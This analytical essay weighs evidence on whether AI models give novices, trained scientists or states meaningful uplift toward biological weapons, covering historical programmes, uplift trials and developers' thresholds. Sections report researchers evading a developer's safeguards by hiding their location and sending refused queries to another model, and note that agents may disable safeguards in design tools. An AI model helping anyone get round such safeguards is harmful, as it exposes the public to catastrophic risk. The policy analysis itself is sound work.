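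For people teaching themselves, how quickly they find out that something has gone wrong, and why, matters more than how complex the project is. The step from chemistry to biology relies on comparing complexity, which is probably the wrong comparison. A person who makes explosives can often learn of a failure soon after it happens. In virology, the mistake may be invisible and the result may take days to appear, by which time there are several possible causes. A project with fewer steps can therefore be harder to learn alone. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that getting a working virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

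Living material also varies in ways that chemicals mostly don't. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that scientists have to adapt every protocol to local equipment, supplies and even water, and that a biological agent can be spoiled at each stage by contamination or a change in its surroundings. A finished agent still has to be made into a weapon, whereas a bomb-maker who has finished the explosive has done most of the technical work.

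Her deeper objection is to narrow definitions of tacit knowledge. Analysts who treat it as tips that nobody has yet written down will find that a language model can supply it. She argues that some personal skill is unconscious. An experienced scientist may do something essential without being aware of it, and so could not describe it to a model or anyone else. Brent and McKelvey can reply that most failures may come from missing tips and few from missing unconscious skill. Argument alone cannot settle this, because it depends on how often people with perfect written advice still fail.

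Breivik's case is weak evidence about how likely a novice is to succeed in biology, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that no novice could.

### Troubleshooting as a written test

SecureBio has better data for its case against the tacit-knowledge barrier. If models trained mostly on text can't acquire virologists' practical know-how, they should do badly when asked why an experiment failed. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions, to check this. Three dozen leading experts, who each took part of the test, averaged 22%. According to the Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help, level with teams of top virologists.

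The test's questions can also include pictures. If a model can read an image of the result, a novice has less to describe in words.

The scores give SecureBio good evidence that models have some practical knowledge beyond what is in textbooks, but only indirect evidence that a novice can use it. The test consists of written questions with answers that someone else can mark, so it measures only the know-how that people can put into words, and even a perfect score would not show how much the rest matters. It also starts at the point where a person has noticed a problem and gathered the relevant facts. The one large laboratory trial of novices, which the US non-profit Active Site published in February 2026, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

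Even so, the argument that AI widens the pool of people who could make biological weapons has gained influential supporters. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, based at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, held a public meeting on AI on 4 June 2026 and then made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its programme against biological threats. In its update, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the commission writes that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape" and that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. It gives nearly as much attention to defence, calling for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and tracing the origin of an outbreak. It also notes that no federal framework requires developers to assess biological risk before release.

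As evidence of uplift, the commissioners rely on controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a frontier model. They cite no source for this, although they do for their neighbouring claim about DNA screening. They also write that a gap "closed" within months over successive generations of models, without explaining which gap. They presumably mean the one between novices and experts, since closing the gap between people with and without AI would imply that uplift had vanished. Either way, the trials measured planning, which belongs to Mitre's first pool. The commissioners' call for repeatable trials against "meaningful baselines" suggests that they do not think the evidence is complete.

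### What the developers' thresholds mean

The developers had to turn this argument into rules about when to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run software for its user, as having reached this threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better, so small improvements could together take a model past it. This approach is sensible because a series of releases can add up to a serious risk even if each looks harmless compared with the last.

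The test results were mixed:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's other models but still fell short of the median scientist with a PhD, who scored 42%.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, written so that only people in the field would know the answers, all the models beat a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile (63%), but none matched the experts' consensus answers (80%).

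GPT-4o beat experts on a written test, but OpenAI had not treated it as "High", so that result was evidently not enough to cross the threshold.

OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that does not refuse requests. They thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. Inexperienced users, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts saw the real threat as a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

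Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold and, as a precaution, if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and against theft of the model. The company wrote that it might relax these safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

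Claude's recent progress had made Anthropic wary. The company's red team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, reported that within a year Claude had gone from doing worse than world-class experts on SecureBio's virology test to comfortably beating them. The ASL-3 safeguards match the idea of AI as a mentor fairly closely, because they aim to block long chains of help with a weapons project and do not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up. They include classifiers, separate models that check conversations as they happen.

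Companies therefore conclude that they "cannot rule out" uplift when they have not shown that a model is harmless. A model that really helps novices will lead to this conclusion, but so will a harmless model if the tests are too crude to clear it. The 2025 decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic were reasonable precautions given the possible harm, but neither was a finding of uplift. They also do not count as two independent confirmations, since both companies used SecureBio's questions.

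Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for help with existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. This is a judgement about what the model can do, not an estimate of how often a novice with access to it would succeed. CB-1 is more relevant to the wider-pool argument, which requires only that many more people become able to do what a few experts can already do.

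## The case that skill, materials and intent still stand in the way

Sceptics expect that very few novices would make much progress on a biological weapon, even with a model that reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. They argue that nobody can learn hands-on skill from text, that materials and laboratories are hard to get, and that hardly anyone wants to use such a weapon. It is better to assess these claims separately, though people often combine them into a general belief that biological weapons are harder to make than they look. A good AI adviser might supply skill without supplying a laboratory or a motive, and leading sceptics disagree about whether materials are much of an obstacle.

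### What weapons scientists had to learn

The best evidence on skill comes from interviews with former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University and Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists produce and share knowledge, conducted them. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that civilian expertise transferred badly to weapons work. When the Soviet Union opened a virology centre called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades, although their programme could recruit from Harvard and MIT. Skill with one agent also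 helped little with another, so a group that failed and switched agents had to start learning again.

Vogel found something similar in peaceful research. She studied the New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s, where much depended on one preparatory step that biology courses routinely teach. A researcher came from Belgium to learn it, mastered it after about a year, and could not repeat it when he got home. A difference in the water may have been the cause, but nobody was sure. Brent and McKelvey used the same virus to test whether language models give accurate guidance. Vogel's case shows that accurate guidance can still leave out what someone needs to make a procedure work.

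Scientific papers also leave out a great deal. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote from this research. Egert mentions a controversial bird flu experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, which the scientists then reported in eight pages. Michael Imperiale similarly warns that in virology a person can know every step of an experiment and still not get it to work.

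Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people trying to reproduce a result also need to see that it can be done. British physicists dismissed Soviet measurements of sapphire as too good to be true until a Russian visitor repeated them in a British laboratory. The British then took about a year to match him. Someone working alone with a chatbot gets instructions but no demonstration, and may give up well before a year has passed.

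However, biologists now document far more of their know-how than they did during the Cold War. Online protocols, videos and language models are steadily making it easier to learn the skills that people can put into words, though not the skills they use unconsciously.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's predictions also looks doubtful now. In an interview that George Mason University (2024) publicised that January, the interviewer asked whether she would worry about a tool that could look at a dish and judge whether the cells were healthy. She doubted that anyone could build that kind of knowledge into a machine. Models now outscore expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, some of which include pictures. Choosing the right answer about someone else's photograph is easier than running an experiment, but it is close enough to her example to make the confident version of her view hard to defend.

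Her better argument is that new tools bring new problems, which take expertise to notice. She told the Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. This argument gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, although a novice may still describe the problem badly to the model.

### Two programmes that money did not save

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), an article that preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that besides the right information and experts, a bioweapons programme needs managers who organise the work well and people who can learn from one another. Covert programmes suffer most, because the secrecy that protects them also stops knowledge from spreading. Their leaders also tend to choose staff for loyalty; South Africa's programme at one point had a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

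The Soviet Union had almost unlimited resources by comparison. It secretly continued its programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still judges that the programme achieved far less than its money and scientists should have allowed. The government built facilities far apart and kept their staffs from talking to each other. Under rigid planning and political interference, people learned to show that they had followed the correct procedure, and some faked their results.

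Jacques Hymans, who also reviewed the book, thinks it never properly defines success. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Hymans writes that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet the book treats the Soviet anthrax weapon as unfinished until years later. An army wants a weapon that it can aim and store, and that spares its own troops, but a terrorist who only wants to kill many people can do without most of that.

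This objection is serious because it means the long timelines of state programmes overstate the difficulty for some attackers. But the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from a large state plant with trained staff, and Hymans himself calls the lone terrorist with a basement weapon a Hollywood fantasy. If his argument is right, an attacker has less to do after production, but production is no easier.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried biological weapons first. Much of what analysts know about this work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on insiders' accounts. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties, and millions of dollars for unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied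 veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly sprayed what it hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax at targets including Japan's parliament, and apparently harmed nobody.

Some of the reasons were organisational. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), senior members ran the projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. Police pressure was light but very disruptive. When officers arrested three leaders over a land fraud, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. The cult also sprayed its supposed toxin even though mice that received it had stayed healthy.

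Bad management cannot be the whole explanation, because the same leaders, with the same money and secrecy, did make sarin, which killed 20 people in two attacks. Danzig argues that a trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry but needs "a hands-on feel" to grow bacteria. The cult's chemists may also have been better than its biologists. Bleek credits the biologists with some relevant expertise, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they had none that applied to the agents they chose. If Bleek is right, the failure is stronger evidence for the sceptics, because even some expertise and a large budget were not enough.

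A language model might have stood in for the bacteriologist the cult lacked. With a good enough adviser, one person might not need a team, and would avoid most of the problems of secrecy and loyalty that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. I think this is the most important reply to her organisational argument, and we cannot answer it from historical cases. But better advice would have done little for leaders who carried on after seeing healthy mice. Bleek warns, however, that later groups may be less inept.

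### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters sent to American politicians and news organisations in the autumn of 2001 are the main counterexample. They killed five people and made 17 more ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

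If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone, a biological attack does not always need a team, a large budget or good management, which weakens the argument that organisation is the main barrier. Soon after the letters, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian weapons scientist how terrorists might make an anthrax weapon. The scientist first said it was easy, but after going through the stages he decided that no single person would have all the expertise. According to the FBI's account, Ivins had enough expertise for his attack, although a few contaminated letters are far less ambitious than the weapons the Russian had worked on.

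The same case supports the claim about skill, because the suspect had spent his career working with the agent in a government laboratory and already had nearly everything a novice would lack. According to Bleek, the letters and Aum's programme are the only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and release an aerosolised biological weapon. Aum was rich but lacked the right experience, and its programme failed, while the letters killed people. Two cases are far too few to establish a general rule, but they fit the view that experience matters more than money.

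### Are materials the harder obstacle?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) counts equipment and materials, along with laboratory skill, among the "formidable barriers" to an attack. Depending on the agent, a project needs anything from basic laboratory equipment to a well-funded team with extensive testing facilities. Egert adds that it needs a steady, unnoticed supply of clean electricity for several years.

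Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this emphasis on materials and equipment is mostly a mistake carried over from nuclear weapons. A country cannot make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the equipment for producing them is expensive, specialised and hard to hide. Biological equipment has many ordinary uses and is sold openly. In her view, access to it is a very poor predictor of whether a group will succeed. Even in the nuclear case, equipment was not enough for Libya, which bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and left them in their crates because nobody knew how to use them.

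If materials are the main obstacle, a chatbot does not remove it, and governments should focus on screening orders and protecting stocks. If knowledge is the main obstacle, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, the sceptical case depends much more on AI failing to supply that knowledge. Progress in AI could therefore weaken her argument more than Peppin and colleagues'.

Aum's experience suggests that controls on materials help even when they don't make the materials scarce. The cult had plenty of money but avoided the legitimate collections that supply microbes to researchers, presumably because it feared investigators could trace an order. Bleek thinks it most likely never obtained a harmful strain.

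Attackers might be able to hire services instead of running their own laboratory. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Hamza Chaudhry describes "cloud labs", companies whose robots carry out experiments that a customer sends in as instructions. In principle, an attacker could have an AI write the instructions and do no lab work themselves. Only some of these companies screen for dangerous requests. Costs are also falling. Chaudhry cites the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, which researchers recreated from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

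The horsepox team were professional virologists, however, so the price is weak evidence of what an amateur could do with the same money. A customer who hires a laboratory also has to specify the work and recognise a bad result, and each company involved adds another chance that someone will become suspicious. Hired services therefore weaken the barrier most for people who already know what to ask for, and weaken it for others only if AI can work out what to ask for on their behalf. Experiments are needed to establish how well AI can do this.

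### How many people want to do it?

Biological attacks are rare even by the standards of terrorism. Derrick Tin and colleagues (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks since 1970, and found 33 that used biological agents up to 2019. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one attack in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, none of whom died.

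The true number of attempts is certainly higher, because a database of reported attacks misses the ones that nobody notices. The Japanese authorities did not notice Aum's spraying in 1990. When neighbours complained about a foul smell in 1993, the police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. Counting such failures would lower the success rate further, but it would also show that more people have tried.

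Egert argues that few terrorists have turned to biological weapons because they have easier options. He gives the deliberately extreme example of the Islamic State, which controlled the Mosul Dam in Iraq in 2014 and could have blown it up with a few thousand dollars' worth of explosives. A biological weapon might take years and then not work. Breivik, the self-taught bomb-maker in Brent and McKelvey's argument, also illustrates the point. Bleek notes that his manifesto advocated biological weapons, anthrax in particular, but he attacked with a bomb and guns.

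Intent can also change. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara came to suspect that the Americans had said this to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that governments should publicise how difficult the weapons are to make. Alexander Montgomery, a third reviewer of her book, half-seriously suggests instead letting would-be attackers waste their efforts, since their attempts also reveal what they intend. Official warnings about AI, accurate or not, could draw groups to biological weapons in the way al-Zawahiri described.

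The larger problem is that a low number of attempts could mean either that people don't want these weapons or that they want them but expect to fail. MI5's director general thinks that plenty of terrorists have wanted them, which points to the second explanation. If so, attempts have been rare partly because of the barriers, and the past would be a poor guide to a future in which AI had removed one. Even the past risk is uncertain, because fifty years without a mass-casualty attack by a non-state group is compatible with a yearly risk of anything from nearly zero to about 6%.

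Experts offer a better test of intent, because lack of skill is not what stops them. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If that number has been roughly constant since 2001, one lethal attack in 25 years works out at one per 750,000 person-years, which is a very low rate. But if AI made another million people as capable, and they were no more malicious, the same rate would produce more than one attack a year. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single case, which killed five people. Sceptics can also answer that AI will not make a million people as capable as experts, but that argument relies on the claim about skill rather than the claim about intent.

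### The critics of the AI evidence

Peppin and colleagues also question whether anyone has shown that AI raises the risk. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One, with about ten students, did not compare the models with the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's of 100 found no statistically significant gain, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving enough detail to judge it. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four studies. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had similarly concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk, because they offered nothing that was not already on the internet.

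Peppin and colleagues' best argument is that all four studies tested information and planning, and they knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at any later stage. They asked researchers to study the whole chain from idea to release. They had less reason to be reassured that the studies found no gains, since studies of 45 and 100 people could easily miss a modest effect. Some of the group worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have a commercial interest in lighter rules, just as other developers may gain from seeming powerful. They still called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

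The review by Peppin and colleagues covered models that are now about two years old or more. It quoted OpenAI's 2024 view that its o1 models could not enable non-experts to make a biological threat, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace. OpenAI was no longer confident of this when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The review considered the risk worth preparing for, and Stephen Casper, one of the reviewers, went on to co-write *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of open-weight models by filtering their training data.

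Other specialists still accept parts of the sceptical case. At the roundtable in June 2025, several participants said that tacit knowledge and the variability of experiments still limit what AI can do in biology, but participants also warned against assuming that today's bottlenecks will last. The Active Site trial, which tested novices in a laboratory, has since provided the most direct support for the sceptics. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project, bought biological materials or made a dangerous agent without supervision. This finding weakens claims that such projects are already common. It is much less informative about people who use AI and fail, because a project that failed as quietly as Aum's first one would leave very little public evidence.

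## The case that trained scientists and states gain more than novices

If most people cannot make a biological weapon because they lack hands-on skill, that barrier does not stop people who already have the skill. A third view starts from this point and holds that AI mostly multiplies existing skill. On this view, governments should worry more about a scientist with a graduate degree, a group that can pay for a laboratory, or a state programme than about an untrained loner with a chatbot.

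This view is compatible with most of what the sceptics say about tacit knowledge. The Soviet virologists were already trained scientists, yet they needed about five years to learn weapons work. The argument depends on how much of that time a good model could have saved.

### Why the same model helps some people more

Suppose a project needs both a sound design and competent laboratory work. In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI raises everyone's chance of getting the design right from 10% to 50%, a figure kept the same for all for simplicity. A specialist with a 50% chance of managing the laboratory work goes from a 5% chance of overall success to 25%. A novice with a 1% chance of managing it goes from 0.1% to 0.5%. AI multiplies both people's chances by five, but the specialist gains 20 percentage points and the novice gains 0.4.

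Experts therefore gain more in percentage points, but not proportionally. This doesn't settle which group adds more to the risk. In this example, 50 novices who try add as many successes as one specialist who tries, so someone could accept every number and still worry more about novices because there are more of them. The counterargument is that few novices would persist long enough to count as having tried, and that a specialist who succeeded could probably do more harm.

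Specialists are also better at catching a model's mistakes. Suppose a project has ten steps, the model is right about each one 90% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the work. A novice who catches no mistakes gets usable advice at every step 35% of the time, and a specialist who catches four mistakes in five does so 82% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, the figures rise to 90% and 98%. This advantage shrinks as models improve, but the specialist's advantage in doing the laboratory work may not.

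Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, lists many mistakes of this kind. Expert testers found that the model gave figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them, and testers could tell which only by working the figures out again. It tended to build on whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes after identifying a flaw in it. Its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. In chemistry, testers with more expertise got more out of the model. This fits what OpenAI's outside experts had said about ChatGPT agent in 2025.

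Anthropic judged that its weaker model Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. It was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

### Mythos 5 and well-resourced teams

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with extra classifiers that pass questions about advanced biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model falls short of CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

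These two judgements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts. A model that makes an expert team faster and more likely to succeed can stay below the threshold if the team still needs its experts. That distinction offers limited reassurance to a government worried about a rival's laboratories. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem, since it restricted Fable 5 in biology even though the model had not crossed the threshold.

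The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist produced better and more feasible plans than all three plant disease pairs. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

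This result supports the view that AI helps trained people, but not the view that the most expert people gain the most. If the model closed the gap between generalists and specialists, the generalists must have gained more. Trained scientists working outside their own field may gain the most, because they know enough to check and carry out advice but lack the specialised knowledge the model provides.

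Six pairs are far too few to be sure of this. If background made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five by chance. Everyone had the model, so the exercise cannot show how the two groups would have compared without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate.

In another Anthropic exercise, which was closer to the real threat, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a heavy user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquisition and production. Every plan had at least one critical gap. Sceptics would expect the weak help with production, even for teams that included a biologist with a PhD.

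A more basic objection is that a model adds little because a state can hire the experts it needs. This is probably true of a large programme that runs for decades. It is less convincing for a secret programme, where each new recruit may talk, or for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had money but lacked a good bacteriologist. A model may be most useful to an organisation that could pay an expert but thinks it too risky to approach one.

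Such an organisation would still need access to the model. Anthropic believes a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. It does not think such states are currently prioritising this.

### The people nobody has tested

Most uplift trials have studied either novices or people with doctorates. Hardly any have studied people in between, such as laboratory technicians, master's students and biologists who have moved into other work. The labels given to participants make this gap easy to miss. Anthropic describes the ten chemists in its chemistry trial as non-experts, although all had PhDs and lacked only the relevant speciality. The seven with access to the model did significantly better than the three with only the internet, but this result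 applies to trained scientists, not the public.

The developers' attention has also moved directly from novices to experts. In an outside review of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds. Its assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up.

A trial that directly compared levels of training would have to be large. Testing whether experienced people gain 5 points more than beginners takes roughly four times as many participants as testing whether everyone gains 5 points, because the researchers must estimate two effects and then compare them. Recruiting enough people with scarce skills would also be hard. Until somebody runs such a trial, the claim that AI helps trained people more than novices rests mostly on expert opinion and a few small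 exercises.

### Five cases from Claude's users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. All of them worked from places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they got access by using intermediaries or hiding their location.

| Research | What Claude did | How the safeguards performed |
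|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, with work planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune-evasion genes in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Let it through, as the proposal focused on weakening the virus |
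| An atlas of venom toxins, with new painkillers and antidepressants among the aims | Helped to build the atlas and a system for optimising toxins | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Let most of the work through |

Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator of the platform behind the requests was back within days of the ban. The operator had also arranged to send questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. If another model will do the same work, both the marginal risk from Claude and the benefit of its refusal are smaller.

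The safeguards let most of the toxin work through by design. They are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and a trained scientist's questions about new compounds look much like drug research. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably tell toxin work from drug research by the questions alone. It wants to offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

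Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries. It calls the cases evidence that state-linked researchers are doing significant dual-use work and evading its controls to use Claude, but not evidence of an imminent threat. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody was announcing a plan to kill everybody and that the situation was "incredibly nuanced".

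Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is more cautious still. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying that nobody can tell from these cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence that the country has an active programme. Military laboratories, including American ones, study infectious diseases to protect their own troops.

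Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude. The vague progress reports are harder to explain by the regional block, which gives nobody a reason to obscure which toxin they are studying, but ordinary state secrecy might explain them.

Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Scientists can therefore contribute to a weapon without knowing it. The comparison is fair, but it makes suspicion almost impossible to refute, because even if a researcher proved they meant well, their research could still serve a weapons programme.

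The cases show that trained scientists want these models enough to take some trouble to get access. They are much weaker evidence that the scientists gained a dangerous ability. Anthropic estimated that its help with the bird flu research was limited and mainly clerical, and writing a grant application in an hour is far from making a virus. The cases also cannot show that scientists gain more than novices. Anthropic chose its most notable examples, and its search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" would naturally find scientists. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

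### Design tools and the agents that run them

Biological design tools are the main reason to think that AI could give experts new capabilities as well as save them time. The tools learn patterns shared by working genes and proteins, so scientists can use them to predict the effect of a change or generate sequences not found in nature. A laboratory can then test a batch of designs and use the results to choose the next batch.

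In the best-known public demonstration, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus that infects bacteria. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. AI design has moved beyond single molecules to a complete virus, which needs several parts that work together.

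The result does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people, let alone one that starts a pandemic. Viruses that infect bacteria do not infect human cells, and many of them have very small genomes. Bacteria are also cheap to grow, and a laboratory can soon see whether a virus kills them, so it can keep testing after many designs fail. A human pathogen would have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread between people. Cell cultures and animals are imperfect guides to how well a virus spreads between people, and testing this on people would be unethical.

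Anyone designing a human pathogen would also lack much of the necessary data. Experts cited by Bettelheim and Owens warn that training models on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. If they are right, controlling a fairly small body of data may matter more than controlling the tools.

General-purpose models are meanwhile getting better at the design work. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to learn how unfamiliar RNA sequences behave from a small set of measurements and then design better ones. The model's average result on the prediction part beat 90% of the 57 skilled people who had tried it. In another test, Mythos 5 predicted which altered shells of harmless gene-therapy viruses would assemble correctly. Using only its own reasoning, it did better than a simple application of a public protein model. Anthropic treats both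 results as early indicators, because assembling a shell is only one of many things a working virus must do.

Users of the specialised tools must currently choose the right tool, prepare the inputs, write some code, interpret the output and pass it to the next tool. An AI agent could take over much of this work, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In its July 2026 brief, the forum distinguishes the danger that more people could use existing capabilities from the danger that skilled groups could develop threats that would otherwise be impractical, which it calls raising the ceiling of harm. It expects sophisticated states and other expert groups to be particularly interested in agents that reduce bottlenecks or make their work harder to detect or trace.

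Most of the brief is a forecast based on conversations with experts, but it also cites two recent RAND studies. One found that agents can already do some initial work in selecting and operating biological tools. The other suggests that restrictions built into individual tools will not be enough alone, because an agent may ignore or disable them. The forum therefore recommends safeguards at several levels, from the model to DNA synthesis screening.

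AI agents that operate design tools also weaken part of the case that experts gain most, because they supply computing skills that only some experts have. A virologist who cannot program might gain more from them than a computational biologist. A novice would get the same designs but would still have to make and test them.

### Rival programmes and what states believe about them

American officials say more about which states have biological weapons capabilities than about whether AI is improving them. In 2026, the intelligence agencies judged that China, North Korea and Russia probably maintain the capability, which is a weaker claim than saying that they have active programmes. The State Department went further in its 2024 report on arms control compliance, assessing that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. On China, it reported concerns about dual-use research but did not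 reach the same conclusion. The head of MI5 named no state when he warned about new pathogens in October 2026.

The closest thing to a public link between AI and a rival programme is indirect. In the venom case, Anthropic mentions that international compliance assessments had raised concerns about the use of AI in the country concerned for weapons based on that class of toxins. It names neither the country nor the assessments, so outsiders cannot check how strong the concerns were.

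AI would probably help some states more than others. A country with many virologists would mainly save time, while one with a weaker scientific base might gain new abilities. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development or will within two to three years. The experts saw lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as the main threat. The survey only records opinion, but it suggests that many specialists are still more concerned about novices than experts.

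Ability only partly explains why a state pursues biological weapons. Nathan Paxton, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, points out that these weapons can be devastating and cheap but are slower and less predictable than other weapons, so it is not obvious why a state would want them. He argues that the decision depends on larger aims, such as security, prestige or regime survival, and that these aims change with how a state sees its rivals.

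Paxton applies this to the United States and China. American leaders talk of keeping their advantage in AI and shutting China out, while some prominent people give AI a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders might reasonably feel threatened by a rival that wants sole control of such a technology. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, Paxton argues that leaders tend to assume the worst and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. China might therefore come to believe that the United States wants biological weapons, and act on that belief regardless of what American laboratories are doing.

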